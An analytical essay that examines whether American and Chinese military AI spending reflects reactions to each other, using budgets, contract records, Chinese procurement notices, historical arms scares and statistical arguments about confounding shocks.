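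Japan's figures measure a change in priorities better than the American ones, because its defence ministry plans spending by capability and published amounts for two successive programmes under the same heading. Under the five-year programme it adopted in December 2022, the ministry intended to sign contracts worth about ¥1 trillion for unmanned systems, compared with about ¥100 billion in the previous programme. But many unmanned systems use little AI, and the plan does not separate Japan's reaction to China from what it learned from the war in Ukraine.

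China announces a total defence budget every March. For 2025 it was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion, up 7.2 per cent. SIPRI's estimate of actual spending that year, $336 billion, is about a third higher because it includes items the official budget leaves out. China's 2019 defence white paper divided spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, but it gave no figure for AI and its spending data stopped at 2017.

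### What cannot be known about Chinese military AI

The published categories are too broad to reveal even a large change in military AI spending. In 2017 equipment made up 41 per cent of China's official defence budget. If the share was the same in 2025, equipment cost about 730 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion. Spending on AI could have risen from 1 per cent of that (about $1 billion) to 10 per cent (about $10 billion) without changing the official total, if China had spent less on other equipment.

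Some of the relevant spending may also be outside the defence budget. State-owned arms manufacturers do their own research, civilian ministries pay for work with military uses, and local governments put money into technology funds. Including all of this would make the total much too high, because most of it pays for civilian technology, but leaving it all out would make the total too low. Outside analysts have tried to estimate the military part, but their results depend heavily on which programmes they include.

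Price differences also make American and Chinese budgets hard to compare. Chinese engineers and factories generally cost less than American ones, so a dollar converted at the market exchange rate buys more in China. Comparing converted totals would understate China's effort, and no reliable price index for military AI exists to correct for this.

Official Chinese figures also cannot show whether spending on military AI has grown faster than the rest of the defence budget, or whether any growth began before or after a particular American investment.

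## What do contracts and procurement announcements show?

A contract is better evidence than a budget request, because it shows that a government has found a seller and agreed on terms. The United States publishes most of its unclassified contracts, and China's armed forces have published thousands of theirs. Both sets of records leave out secret work. News reports also often cite the contract ceiling, which may be many times what the government has committed.

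### Finding AI in American records

US agencies post what they want to buy on SAM.gov and later name the winner there. USAspending records the money they have committed. A typical entry gives the buyer, the seller, a one-line description, the sum obligated so far, the dates, the place of work, and codes for the industry and product. No field gives the reason for the purchase, so an entry for a drone contract looks the same whether the buyer feared a Chinese start-up or needed to replace worn-out equipment.

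The industry codes don't help much in finding AI contracts, because nearly all of them fall under two broad headings, one for professional and technical services and one for information. Analysts therefore search the contract descriptions. In the Brookings Institution study *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted contracts whose description included "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

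A search like this can miss very large purchases. As of March 2026, the Pentagon had obligated $270.1 million on an order for Maven, its main AI system for analysing intelligence and finding targets. The order's description is "CDAO MSS task order" followed by a contract number, according to a copy of the record on Voidly, a site that republishes public data. Only someone who knew that MSS stands for Maven Smart System would find it.

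The search can also catch the wrong contracts. An earlier Brookings study, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), reports that AI Solutions had the most contracts in the older data, with 69. Some of those may have matched because of the company's name. The count would also rise if an office added "AI" to the description of software it had used for years.

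Delays also cause errors. The Pentagon's entries reach USAspending about 90 days late, and many contracts in the 2026 study had no industry code yet. Commercial sites that copy the records can be much further behind. A page on the contract tracker HigherGov, last updated in August 2025, shows $13.8 million obligated under an agreement with the data analysis company Palantir. Another tracker's total from a few months later is 30 times as high.

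### Palantir's $10 billion

The Army signed that agreement on 31 July 2025. It lets the Army and other parts of the Pentagon buy Palantir's software for up to ten years. The contract announcement listed "the amount of this action" as $10 billion, but in a separate statement the Army said this was the contract's maximum value and that it had not committed to spending it. According to DefenseScoop, the Army must spend a minimum amount but has no obligation to buy more than it wants.

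By the end of December 2025 the Pentagon had obligated $414.1 million, or 4 per cent of the ceiling, according to Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*. The Maven order made up more than half of that. Maven and an order for an Army data platform then grew by a combined $65 million or so, with Voidly putting the Army order at $68.9 million in February 2026. If other orders did not change, the total rose to about $480 million.

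After eight months, the Pentagon had used 4.8 per cent of the agreement's ten-year, $10 billion ceiling. The percentage is low partly because the agreement is new. Spending at an even pace would have used about 6.7 per cent by then. The Pentagon could still spend most of the $10 billion by 2035.

The agreement also took over existing contracts in which Palantir was the main contractor or a subcontractor, so much of the work was not new. Maven had its own contract from 2024, which HigherGov lists with a ceiling of $1.275 billion and $328.9 million obligated. Adding that ceiling to the agreement's would probably count some of the same software twice.

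Neither the savings the Army cited nor the records link the agreement to a foreign weapon. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that an August 2026 Pentagon memo steered up to $244 million of work to Palantir without competition and ordered agencies to find uses for its software. A buyer still looking for uses is unlikely to be responding to one particular threat, although the order could still reflect a general wish to stay ahead of China.

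The same caution applies to Anduril's $20 billion, ten-year agreement with the U.S. Army, whose last five years are optional. Its purpose is clearer, though. The general in charge of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force called it a critical step towards getting defences against drones to work together, and drones are an existing threat.

### The gap across all federal AI contracts

Brookings researchers have published three studies using contract data from the company Leadership Connect. Each study separates the money agencies have obligated from the contracts' "potential value", which is what the contracts could be worth if agencies used them in full.

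| Contracts dated | Number | Potential value | Obligated | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $355 million | $261 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $4.6 billion | $675 million | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $91.8 billion | $7.2 billion | 8% |

Obligations grew almost elevenfold between the second and third rows, while potential value grew twentyfold. A foreign analyst who tracked only potential value would have seen an American build-up about 13 times as large as the sum the government had committed. The Pentagon accounts for about 99 per cent of the potential value in the latest study.

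Larson and colleagues traced most of the gap in 2023 to 251 contracts with round ceilings. Of these, 226 had ceilings of $15 million and 25 had ceilings of $30 million, and agencies had obligated no money under any of them. Together the ceilings come to about $4.1 billion, or nine-tenths of the total potential value. The researchers think officials set each ceiling at the most they had authority to sign for, in case they needed it later. If so, the ceilings reflect rules on signing authority more than any judgement about China.

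The growth rates are less reliable than they look. The third row covers about 30 months and the second about 20, and after adjusting for this, the yearly rate of obligations rose roughly sevenfold. The 2024 study also reports 657 defence contracts but examined only 489 new ones, so some of its totals probably include both old and new contracts.

Another count, in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) from the market research service GovWin IQ, shows growth of only 6 per cent, with $5.6 billion of federal AI obligations over those three years. A broader count probably includes large programmes that had been running for years, whereas a search for "AI" finds more contracts as the term becomes popular. Agencies can also use more AI without spending much more on it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that federal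 agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024.

### What Chinese notices show

The Chinese military publishes some of its procurement requests and contract awards, at least partly to attract bids from civilian companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has studied these notices for several years. In 2021 CSET judged that China's armed forces were spending about as much on AI as the American military, and expected them to keep investing in ways to disrupt American information systems and weaken the US advantage under the sea.

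McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "swarm", then classified each notice both by keywords in its title and with a language model. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. Their definition of AI was broad and included data collection and any hardware that might run AI. Some of the title keywords, such as "software" and "server", would also match many notices for ordinary computing, so the results depend heavily on the other checks.

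Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is less than 0.1 per cent of China's estimated military spending over the two years. It understates China's spending on military AI because the data exclude classified contracts and more than a quarter of the notices gave no price. Companies that do well on a public contract may later win classified ones.

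In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more:

- State-owned companies won about 63 per cent of the known value, with an average contract of about $747,000. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company.
- Companies that did not report state ownership won 764 contracts, more than any other group, but only 26 per cent of the value. Their average contract was worth about $170,000.
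- Universities and research institutes won the remaining 11 per cent.

American officials therefore have some reason to watch Chinese technology companies that mainly serve civilian customers. But the larger contracts went mostly to state-owned companies, and venture funding would be a poor indicator of those contracts. The classification of companies is also uncertain, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies said about themselves and expect that many have informal ties to the state.

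Chinese military buying of AI grew moderately over the period. The notices for January to April 2023 are incomplete, so the fairest comparison uses May to December of each year. The number of awards rose by 20 per cent (the study gives 16 per cent), from 1,039 to 1,249. Their known value rose by 12.5 per cent, faster than China's total military spending has grown in any year of the past decade. Two years are too few to show whether the growth was speeding up, and one or two large contracts could change the result.

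*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 procurement requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications and targeting. Buyers asked for software to combine data from many sensors, help commanders make decisions, recognise faces and produce deepfakes. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

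Many requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. The United States has had all of these in service for decades, so the buyers were seeking new technology to use against an old threat. At least one buyer, however, was preparing for an expected capability that no country had demonstrated. It requested tools to test encryption against attack by quantum computers, but the notice does not link this spending to anyone's investment.

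None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the military was experimenting to learn what works. Such experiments would look much the same from outside whether the military's uncertainty came from a rival's investment or from the technology itself.

Other researchers will find these results hard to check. The requests are no longer available online, so Probasco and colleagues quote from them without identifying individual documents. They also chose not to count requests by type, so the emphasis on American strengths is their judgement after reading a large sample. A request does not show that anyone supplied a working system. If Chinese buyers start publishing fewer notices, the cause could be greater secrecy rather than lower spending.

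### Replicator

The American drone programme Replicator had a public target and deadline that can be compared with its result. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced the programme in August 2023 to field cheap autonomous drones in the air, on land and at sea. DefenseScoop reports that the target was "multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest.

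WTMA's *Trump pushes massive drone surge despite Replicator issues* (2025) describes Replicator as an answer to China's "mass", meaning the number of its ships, missiles and troops, in a possible war in the Indo-Pacific. China already had those forces, so this first step responded to a demonstrated capability and is a weak example of pre-emptive pressure.

The programme also had a domestic purpose. Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, which summarises a Congressional Research Service report, describes it as both a response to China's military mass and a test case for defence innovation. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that its more important aim was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons.

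When deliveries began, Hicks did not reveal which drones had arrived, how many, or who had received them, according to FLYING's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries*. One of the drones was AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The company was making it before Replicator began. Buying more of an existing weapon is a natural response to an opponent with larger forces, and the Pentagon could have done so without believing that China was about to field something new.

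Hicks said in August 2024 that production was on track, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands. Responsible Statecraft contrasts these claims with the Congressional Research Service's finding that only hundreds had arrived by the deadline.

T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase of the programme, still called it a success. He told a Brookings panel that the Pentagon had contracted for thousands more drones, which were still being built (Aviation Today, 2025). Both accounts can be right, since the Pentagon could have ordered thousands of drones and received only hundreds. The exact number is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from failed tests, slow factories or late orders.

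In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that the whole Replicator portfolio had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. This was an administrative change that can be explained without a new Chinese weapon. Drones ordered under Replicator may now arrive under the group's name and look like part of a new build-up.

Replicator is a more plausible source of pre-emptive pressure on China. For two years, Chinese planners had to consider an American promise of thousands of drones when the Pentagon had fielded hundreds at most. If they bought defences against drone swarms because of that promise, they were arming against an expected capability. The procurement notices do not show whether they did. Awards rose between 2023 and 2024, but McFaul and colleagues studied who won them rather than which threat each purchase was meant to meet, and Probasco and colleagues largely left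 out robots and autonomous vehicles. Even clear evidence that China reacted to Replicator would not show that private investors had caused the alarm, because Replicator was a government programme.

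## Do governments read a rival's AI investment as a threat?

American officials have said publicly that Chinese spending on AI worries them, and have often cited sums of money. Chinese military writers have expressed similar worries about American AI, but they mostly cite American plans and technology that already works.

### The $70 billion claim

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then the US Air Force's head of intelligence, said that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. "Go compare what we're spending to what China is spending," she said. Pawlyk (2018), in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*, reported her speech alongside an estimate that the Pentagon had spent $7.4 billion on emerging technologies in fiscal 2017, about a third of it on AI. From these figures, a reader could easily conclude that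 China would soon outspend the United States by almost 30 to one.

That comparison is between a forecast for a whole country and one department's past spending. Jamieson did not explain how her staff had reached the forecast, which required growth of about 80 per cent a year, or say whether it covered private companies as well as the government.

Others soon treated the $70 billion figure as government spending. In July 2019 an opinion article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, contrasted it with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020. MIT Technology Review said the figure "floats around Washington" and called its origin "something of a mystery".

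In December 2019, Acharya and Arnold of Georgetown's CSET published a much lower estimate of the Chinese government's spending on AI research and development. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* put the 2018 total at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. The researchers started with the finance ministry's totals for each kind of research and estimated what share went to AI.

| Kind of research | Total, 2018 | Estimated AI share | AI spending |
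|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian, basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.1–0.3 billion |
| Civilian, applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |

The researchers identified basic AI research by searching the grants of China's main science foundation for terms such as "machine learning". For applied work, they read descriptions of 594 projects the government had offered to fund, and counted how many met a strict definition of AI and how many met a generous one.

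The military estimate is much weaker. China does not publish its military research budget, so Acharya and Arnold took the science spending that the ministry had left unexplained, assumed that up to 100 per cent of it was military, and counted about 60 per cent of that as research. They had no data on the military's priorities, so they assumed that it spent roughly the same share on AI as civilian agencies did. They asked readers to treat the results only as rough orders of magnitude.

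Even so, $70 billion is implausible as a figure for government AI research. The totals in the table add up to about $90 billion, so AI would have had to take more than three-quarters of all Chinese government research spending in 2018. Jamieson's own claim is harder to refute because it was vaguer and could have included everything Chinese companies spent on AI.

Estimates of AI investment based on Chinese announcements can be far too high. *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) warned that it was unclear how much of the money China had announced for AI was being spent. For example, Acharya and Arnold identified 48 state-backed investment funds that might support AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Chinese funds of this kind had typically raised at most a third of their targets, which would leave $209 billion. Even a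 fast-moving fund invested only about a fifth of its capital each year, which would be some $40 billion, and most of that went to other technologies. Acharya and Arnold concluded that the funds had put at most $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, and probably less, so an analyst who treated the combined targets as that year's investment could have overstated it almost eightyfold.

The lower estimate was also easy to misuse. MIT Technology Review took it as a sign that the United States might be outspending China on military AI, then corrected its article to treat the military figures more cautiously. CSET's later study of Chinese military contracts suggested the opposite, and the South China Morning Post reported that China's armed forces might be spending more on AI than the American military.

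American military leaders paid attention to Chinese money. Jamieson described China as the rival with "a lot of purse strings" (Air & Space Forces Magazine), and that September she said the United States must monitor Chinese and Russian strategic investment. The Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy warned about the two countries' military AI investments and then promised to speed up the department's own adoption of AI.

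It is much less clear that the $70 billion figure raised American spending. By one outside count, the Pentagon's planned spending on AI research almost tripled, from about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2019 to $4 billion in 2020, but planners had done much of the work on the 2020 budget before Jamieson spoke. If her figure had alarmed them, requests should have risen in the next two budgets, but the Pentagon's own figures for its AI requests stayed at $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion from 2020 to 2022.

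### What Chinese writers react to

Chinese writers on military AI mention the United States more often than all other countries combined. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States.

Few Chinese authors wrote about the subject before 2015. Zeng links the growth in interest to three events:

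- In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia.
- In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- Later that year the White House published two documents on AI policy and research. China's government issued its own national AI plan in July 2017.

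None of these was a funding round. Alarm at the Third Offset is still good evidence of pre-emptive pressure, because the strategy was largely a plan for weapons that the Pentagon did not yet have. AlphaGo was a working civilian program, and Chinese officers were impressed by what it could do rather than by a private company's investment in it. In 2016, Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University made the usual argument for arming before a threat is certain, warning that an army that fell behind in AI might never recover because a war might not leave it time to catch up.

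Zeng's sample is limited to articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and people who choose to write about military AI tend to favour it. These writers treat the United States as a model as well as a threat, so an officer who wants China to copy an American programme may simply think the programme is a good idea. Zeng does not examine venture capital, so the study cannot show whether Chinese strategists ignore it.

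Official military writing gives more space to what AI could do for China's own forces. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory from the Chinese military's newspaper in 2023 and found that 132 discussed AI. The most common subject was faster decisions by commanders, followed by uncrewed weapons, and many authors described how AI could fail. Some argued that the best armies design future wars rather than merely respond to them. An army with that ambition would want AI even if its rivals were investing little.

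Anxiety about American AI does not always lead to military spending. In another article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng finds that the success of ChatGPT made Chinese leaders worry about losing ground to the United States and about threats to the regime at home. They responded by regulating generative AI to preserve domestic stability.

The clearest Chinese reaction to American venture capital comes from a state newspaper, the Global Times. In *Are the Pentagon and Silicon Valley forming an "AI military-industrial complex"?*, Chen and Yi (2023) told Chinese readers that venture investment in American defence start-ups had risen from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022. The figures came from PitchBook and seem to match its broad count. The reporters named Anduril, Palantir and Shield AI among the firms working with the Pentagon. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at a Beijing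 university, told them that the ties between investors, start-ups and the military would greatly increase America's capacity for war.

Liang recommended that China draw more private capital into dual-use AI and use military contracts to strengthen its ties with AI companies. This reaction to investment shows that information about it reached Chinese analysts. But Liang is an academic, and the advice was to copy how the United States pays for technology, not to build a particular weapon. Liang also thought the United States already led the world in using AI in combat, and the same article described the war in Ukraine as a reason for the Pentagon's interest. It is therefore impossible to say how much of Liang's concern came from the investment.

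Chinese readers can also learn why venture funding is a poor guide to military strength. Chen and Yi reported that the 100 largest venture-backed defence start-ups had raised $42 billion but earned only $2 billion to $5 billion from government contracts, and that some start-ups exaggerated what they could do. In October 2026 the Global Times translated a British article about a new book on the industry, Urban (2026), *Silicon Valley is making weapons: can these tech people be trusted?* The article describes the weapons start-up Mach Industries, which had raised $185 million from investors when the Pentagon had given it just $1.5 million in research contracts. *America is betting everything it has* (2026), published in August by the commercial Chinese news site China.com, called American AI investment a high-stakes gamble. Someone who sees a rival's investment as a gamble may expect it to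 weaken that rival.

Most other Chinese commentary from 2026 concerns American policy or the use of AI. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) discusses the Pentagon's agreements to run eight companies' AI on its classified networks. Mei (2026) argues in *From "artificial intelligence" to "superintelligence"* that Washington is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, accused the United States of building AI into drones and ballistic missiles and said China would never let any country dominate the technology.

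Chinese officials are more restrained in public. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman called for open and inclusive AI development when asked about American AI companies' claims that China's progress threatened the United States (China.com's *Spreading AI threat narratives serves nobody's interests* (2026)). Two days later the defence minister, Dong Jun, asked countries to cooperate on AI and avoid a "zero-sum mindset" (Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*). Neither statement shows what the Chinese military tells its planners. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, found that Chinese leaders worried about an AI arms race but mostly thought military use of AI was inevitable and pursued it aggressively.

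China's purchases offer some evidence that it is reacting to American government programmes. The Decoder reports that some Chinese military projects resemble the Replicator drone programme and the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across its armed services. Resemblance alone does not show that China copied these programmes, since two armies with similar technology may have the same idea.

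### Three earlier alarms

Governments have overestimated a rival's future output before, and later records show where they went wrong.

The British naval scare of 1909 arose partly from reports of German investment in factories. From 1906 H. H. Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the Admiralty that the German manufacturer Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make naval guns and their mountings. Mulliner's company made similar equipment and wanted more orders. When ministers consulted him in March 1909, they already suspected Germany had ordered some battleships early. They told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912.

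Germany had nine. Krupp had expanded, and German shipyards had received some contracts ahead of schedule, but Germany was not secretly building extra ships. The public could read Germany's naval law and budget but not see how fast the yards were working. Winston Churchill, who had argued in cabinet for fewer British ships, later wrote that the secret German dreadnoughts had never existed. By then Britain had ordered eight large warships in a single year, and its naval budget had grown by about a quarter in two years.

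The American "missile gap" also began with an estimate of what a rival could produce. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In 1958, American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet industry could supply about 100 of these missiles by 1960 and 500 by about 1962. Politicians and journalists used forecasts like these to argue that the United States was falling behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960.

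Photographs from spy satellites showed that the Soviet Union had built very few missile launchers. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, and historians now usually put the number at four. The US government kept the photographs secret until 1995, so voters could not check claims about Soviet missiles. Some of the estimators also had an interest in the results. The US Air Force, which would get many of the new American missiles, tended to give higher figures for Soviet forces than the army and navy did.

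Both alarms concerned weapons that already worked. The closest precedent for alarm at unproven AI is the American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist who had co-founded companies that sold AI software, warned in a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck that Japan could come to dominate computing.

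In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and planned to spend about $600 million on it over five years. DARPA promised a self-driving army vehicle, an AI assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The initiative increased military AI spending at a time when Americans feared other countries' investment in unproven technology. DARPA was not responding to a Japanese weapon, since Japan was an ally and Japan's computing project was civilian.

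The public record made the initiative look more like a reaction to Japan than it was. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who later wrote its history from agency records and interviews, found that DARPA's managers had their own reasons for wanting it. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted above all to advance computer science. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would be more willing to pay for military applications. The Japanese project helped them make their case. That project ended in 1992, after costing Japan more than $400 million and failing to meet many of its goals.

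The files show that American officials already wanted the new spending that followed public alarm about a foreign programme. A researcher with only budgets and speeches from 1983 would have seen the programme, the alarm and then the spending, in the order that the theory of pre-emptive arming predicts.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Officials seeking money have a reason to mention China whether or not China prompted the request. In the spring of 2026, while the Pentagon was seeking its $1.5 trillion budget, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in AI (Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026)). The uses he mentioned, such as finding targets faster, already existed. Hegseth may well have been sincere, but the budget request gave him good reason to say this even if he wasn't.

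Companies have a similar incentive. González's *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* describes how large technology companies, venture capital firms and private equity firms benefit from Pentagon contracts worth billions of dollars. Buyers and sellers often make the case together. At a 2025 defence forum, a panel on using AI to gain an advantage over China included the Pentagon's technology chief, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, a venture investor and the head of an AI software company (Reagan Foundation, *Deterrence by Design*, 2025).

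Chinese authors may have the same motive. One of the strongest warnings in Zeng's sample comes from Wang Li, who wrote in 2017 that China "urgently needs to catch up" with American military AI. Wang worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that later won many of the military AI contracts CSET examined. CSET also found Chinese defence experts worried about their own side's insecure networks, poor military data and untrustworthy AI. These assessments may be honest, but they also support the case for a bigger budget.

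A government can change its stated reasons for a purchase without changing the purchase. When the British government confirmed the last four ships of its 1909 programme that July, it cited the dreadnoughts that Italy and Austria-Hungary were planning. Someone who read only the March debates would think that Britain ordered all eight ships because of Germany.

### How words can still commit a government

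Even an insincere statement can affect policy. A minister who has told the public that a rival is about to take the lead will find it awkward to cut the programme that was supposed to prevent it. Officials also create offices, hire staff and sign contracts based on the claim, and the people they employ have reasons to keep the programme going.

The missile gap shows that arms spending can continue after the belief that justified it has been corrected. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and a greater capacity to make Minuteman missiles, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Kennedy had other reasons for the build-up, including protection against a surprise attack.

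Statements can also alarm the rival. If an American general exaggerates Chinese spending to win a larger budget, Chinese officers may take the claim as a sign that the United States is about to arm. The Chinese articles Zeng studied often quote American strategy documents, which were also meant to persuade Congress. Two governments could frighten each other with arguments meant mainly for their own legislatures or leaders.

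### Testing the statements with text analysis

Researchers could test these claims by collecting budget documents, hearings, strategies and military journals from both countries and sorting each passage by what its author was reacting to. The categories would have to separate money from weapons:

| The author reacts to | Example |
|---|---|
| Private investment | Chen and Yi on venture funding for American start-ups |
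| A government plan | Wang on the Third Offset strategy |
| A demonstration | Hu on AlphaGo |
| Deployment | Fudan University on AI in classified Pentagon networks |
| Use in war | Articles that cite drones or AI in Ukraine |

A language model could do the first sorting, but at least two people who read the original language should independently check a sample. They should also record whether the author recommends a new weapon, more research, a change in how the country funds technology, or no action. Researchers cannot draw these distinctions from Zeng's count of articles that mention the United States.

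The $70 billion claim is a useful test because it has a clear starting date and a published correction. Researchers could count how often officials cited the figure before and after December 2019. Officials who believed the figure and budgeted for it should have revised their plans once they accepted the correction, or given a new reason for keeping them. If they kept repeating the figure, or replaced it with another alarming one while their budget requests stayed the same, they were probably using it to justify spending they already wanted.

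Comparing AI with older weapons would also help. Pentagon officials mention China when they ask for ships and missiles too. If they mention it equally often for every kind of programme, references to China in AI budgets are weak evidence that they see its AI investment as a threat. Specific references to that investment would be stronger evidence, especially in planning documents written before officials settled on a budget.

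Internal documents would be the best evidence, because officials have less need to impress the public in them. Officials still use them to persuade, since an air force and a navy also compete for money in secret. American records may take decades to become public, and Chinese military archives are largely closed to foreign researchers. For now, a study of public texts could show what officials said, when they said it and who stood to gain. It could also show whether their stated fears match their spending, but a match would not prove that the fear came first.

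## How can a reaction to a rival be told from war, politics or cheap capital?

Officials' statements are weak evidence of why they spend, so researchers often look for causes in the figures instead. But one state's AI budget can rise alongside another's investment without being a reaction to it, and a real reaction may not appear in the figures.

### When both states move at once

Suppose China responds to American spending on military AI, but the United States does not respond to China's. China adds 50 cents for every extra dollar the US spends, and its spending also varies for domestic reasons, by as much as American spending does. A researcher who uses same-year figures to estimate the US response will find that the US adds 40 cents for every extra dollar China spends, when the true response is zero.

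The error arises because China copies half of each American change. If American spending has a variance of 1, Chinese spending has a variance of 1.25 (0.25 from copying and 1 from its own changes). The covariance, which measures how much the two move together, is 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. Economists call this problem simultaneity, and Smith notes that anyone who estimates Richardson's equations must decide how to deal with it.

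Using the previous year's Chinese figures would help only if governments took at least a year to react and ignored each other's plans. Economists prefer an "instrument", something that changes Chinese spending and affects American decisions only through that spending. An instrument is difficult to find here because almost anything that changes the Chinese military's budget also interests the Pentagon.

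Similar timetables are also weak evidence of a reaction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes military AI as a competition in which states feel they must quickly match each other, and reports that China and Russia are both targeting 2028 to 2030 for major military automation. But China and Russia are partners, so neither is likely to have chosen those years out of fear of the other. Both may be responding to the United States, or to similar forecasts of when the technology will be ready.

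### A shock that moves both

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that smaller wars, such as the one in Ukraine, show that AI weapons work in combat and so shorten "every rival's planning horizon". If American and Chinese planners both study Ukraine and decide to buy drones, their spending will rise together even if neither is reacting to the other. The war could also be a common shock that starts a race, because leaders who come to believe that large numbers of cheap drones win wars will want to make more of them than their rivals.

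Advances in commercial AI can have the same effect. When a new model is much better at interpreting satellite images, armed forces have a reason to buy it and investors have a reason to fund companies that use it. The investment may come first only because investors act faster than defence ministries.

A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the yearly change in each state's military AI spending has two parts. One is a response to shared events and has a variance of 4. The other is particular to that state and has a variance of 1. Neither state reacts to the other. Each state's total variance is 5 and their covariance is 4, so

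*correlation* = 4 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 0.8.

With ten years of data, a researcher could be more likely to find a false race than a real one. A correlation across ten yearly observations must exceed about 0.63 to pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. The two states in the example would pass about four times in five, although neither is reacting to the other. Two states whose reactions to each other produced a correlation of 0.4 would pass only about one time in five.

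One remedy is to estimate the shared part from other countries. If ten other countries feel the same shock equally strongly, and each country's own changes have a variance of 1, controlling for the ten countries' average change cuts the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.09. Cavatorta and Smith (2017), in *Factor models in panels with cross-sectional dependence*, applied this approach, among others, to SIPRI's military spending figures. They found that allowing for links between countries was crucial, and that most of the effect was regional. A worldwide average could therefore miss much of a shock like the war in Ukraine, which affects Europe more than Asia.

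If Japan, South Korea and Australia are also reacting to Chinese AI, subtracting their average spending from American spending removes part of the reaction the researcher is looking for.

Without some such correction, correlations between budgets are weak evidence of what caused them. Skogstad (2015), in *Defence Budgets in the Post-Cold War Era*, studied 124 countries over 16 years and found that countries close to each other by the study's weighting tended to have similarly high or low defence budgets. We would expect this if countries react to their neighbours, but also if neighbours face the same wars.

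Shocks can also affect budgets after a delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Boosts Defense Stocks, at Least for Now* quotes an analyst who expects American purchases to surge in 2027 or 2028 as the Pentagon replaces weapons it used against Iran, and then to level off. If that happens, the surge will follow the 2026 boom in venture funding and could look like a response to it, even if the war was the cause.

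### How much do war and politics matter?

Amodeo and Briganti (2025), in *High-Frequency Cross-Sectional Identification of Military News Shocks*, measured how much wars, elections and budget deals changed the amount investors expected the United States to spend on defence. They reasoned that a larger defence budget should help a company more if a larger share of its sales goes to the Pentagon. If investors expect the Pentagon to buy 10 per cent more, shares in a company that makes 70 per cent of its sales to the Pentagon should rise by about 7 per cent, and shares in one that makes 30 per cent should rise by about 3 per cent. A researcher can therefore use the differences between companies' share price rises to estimate how much more defence spending investors expect.

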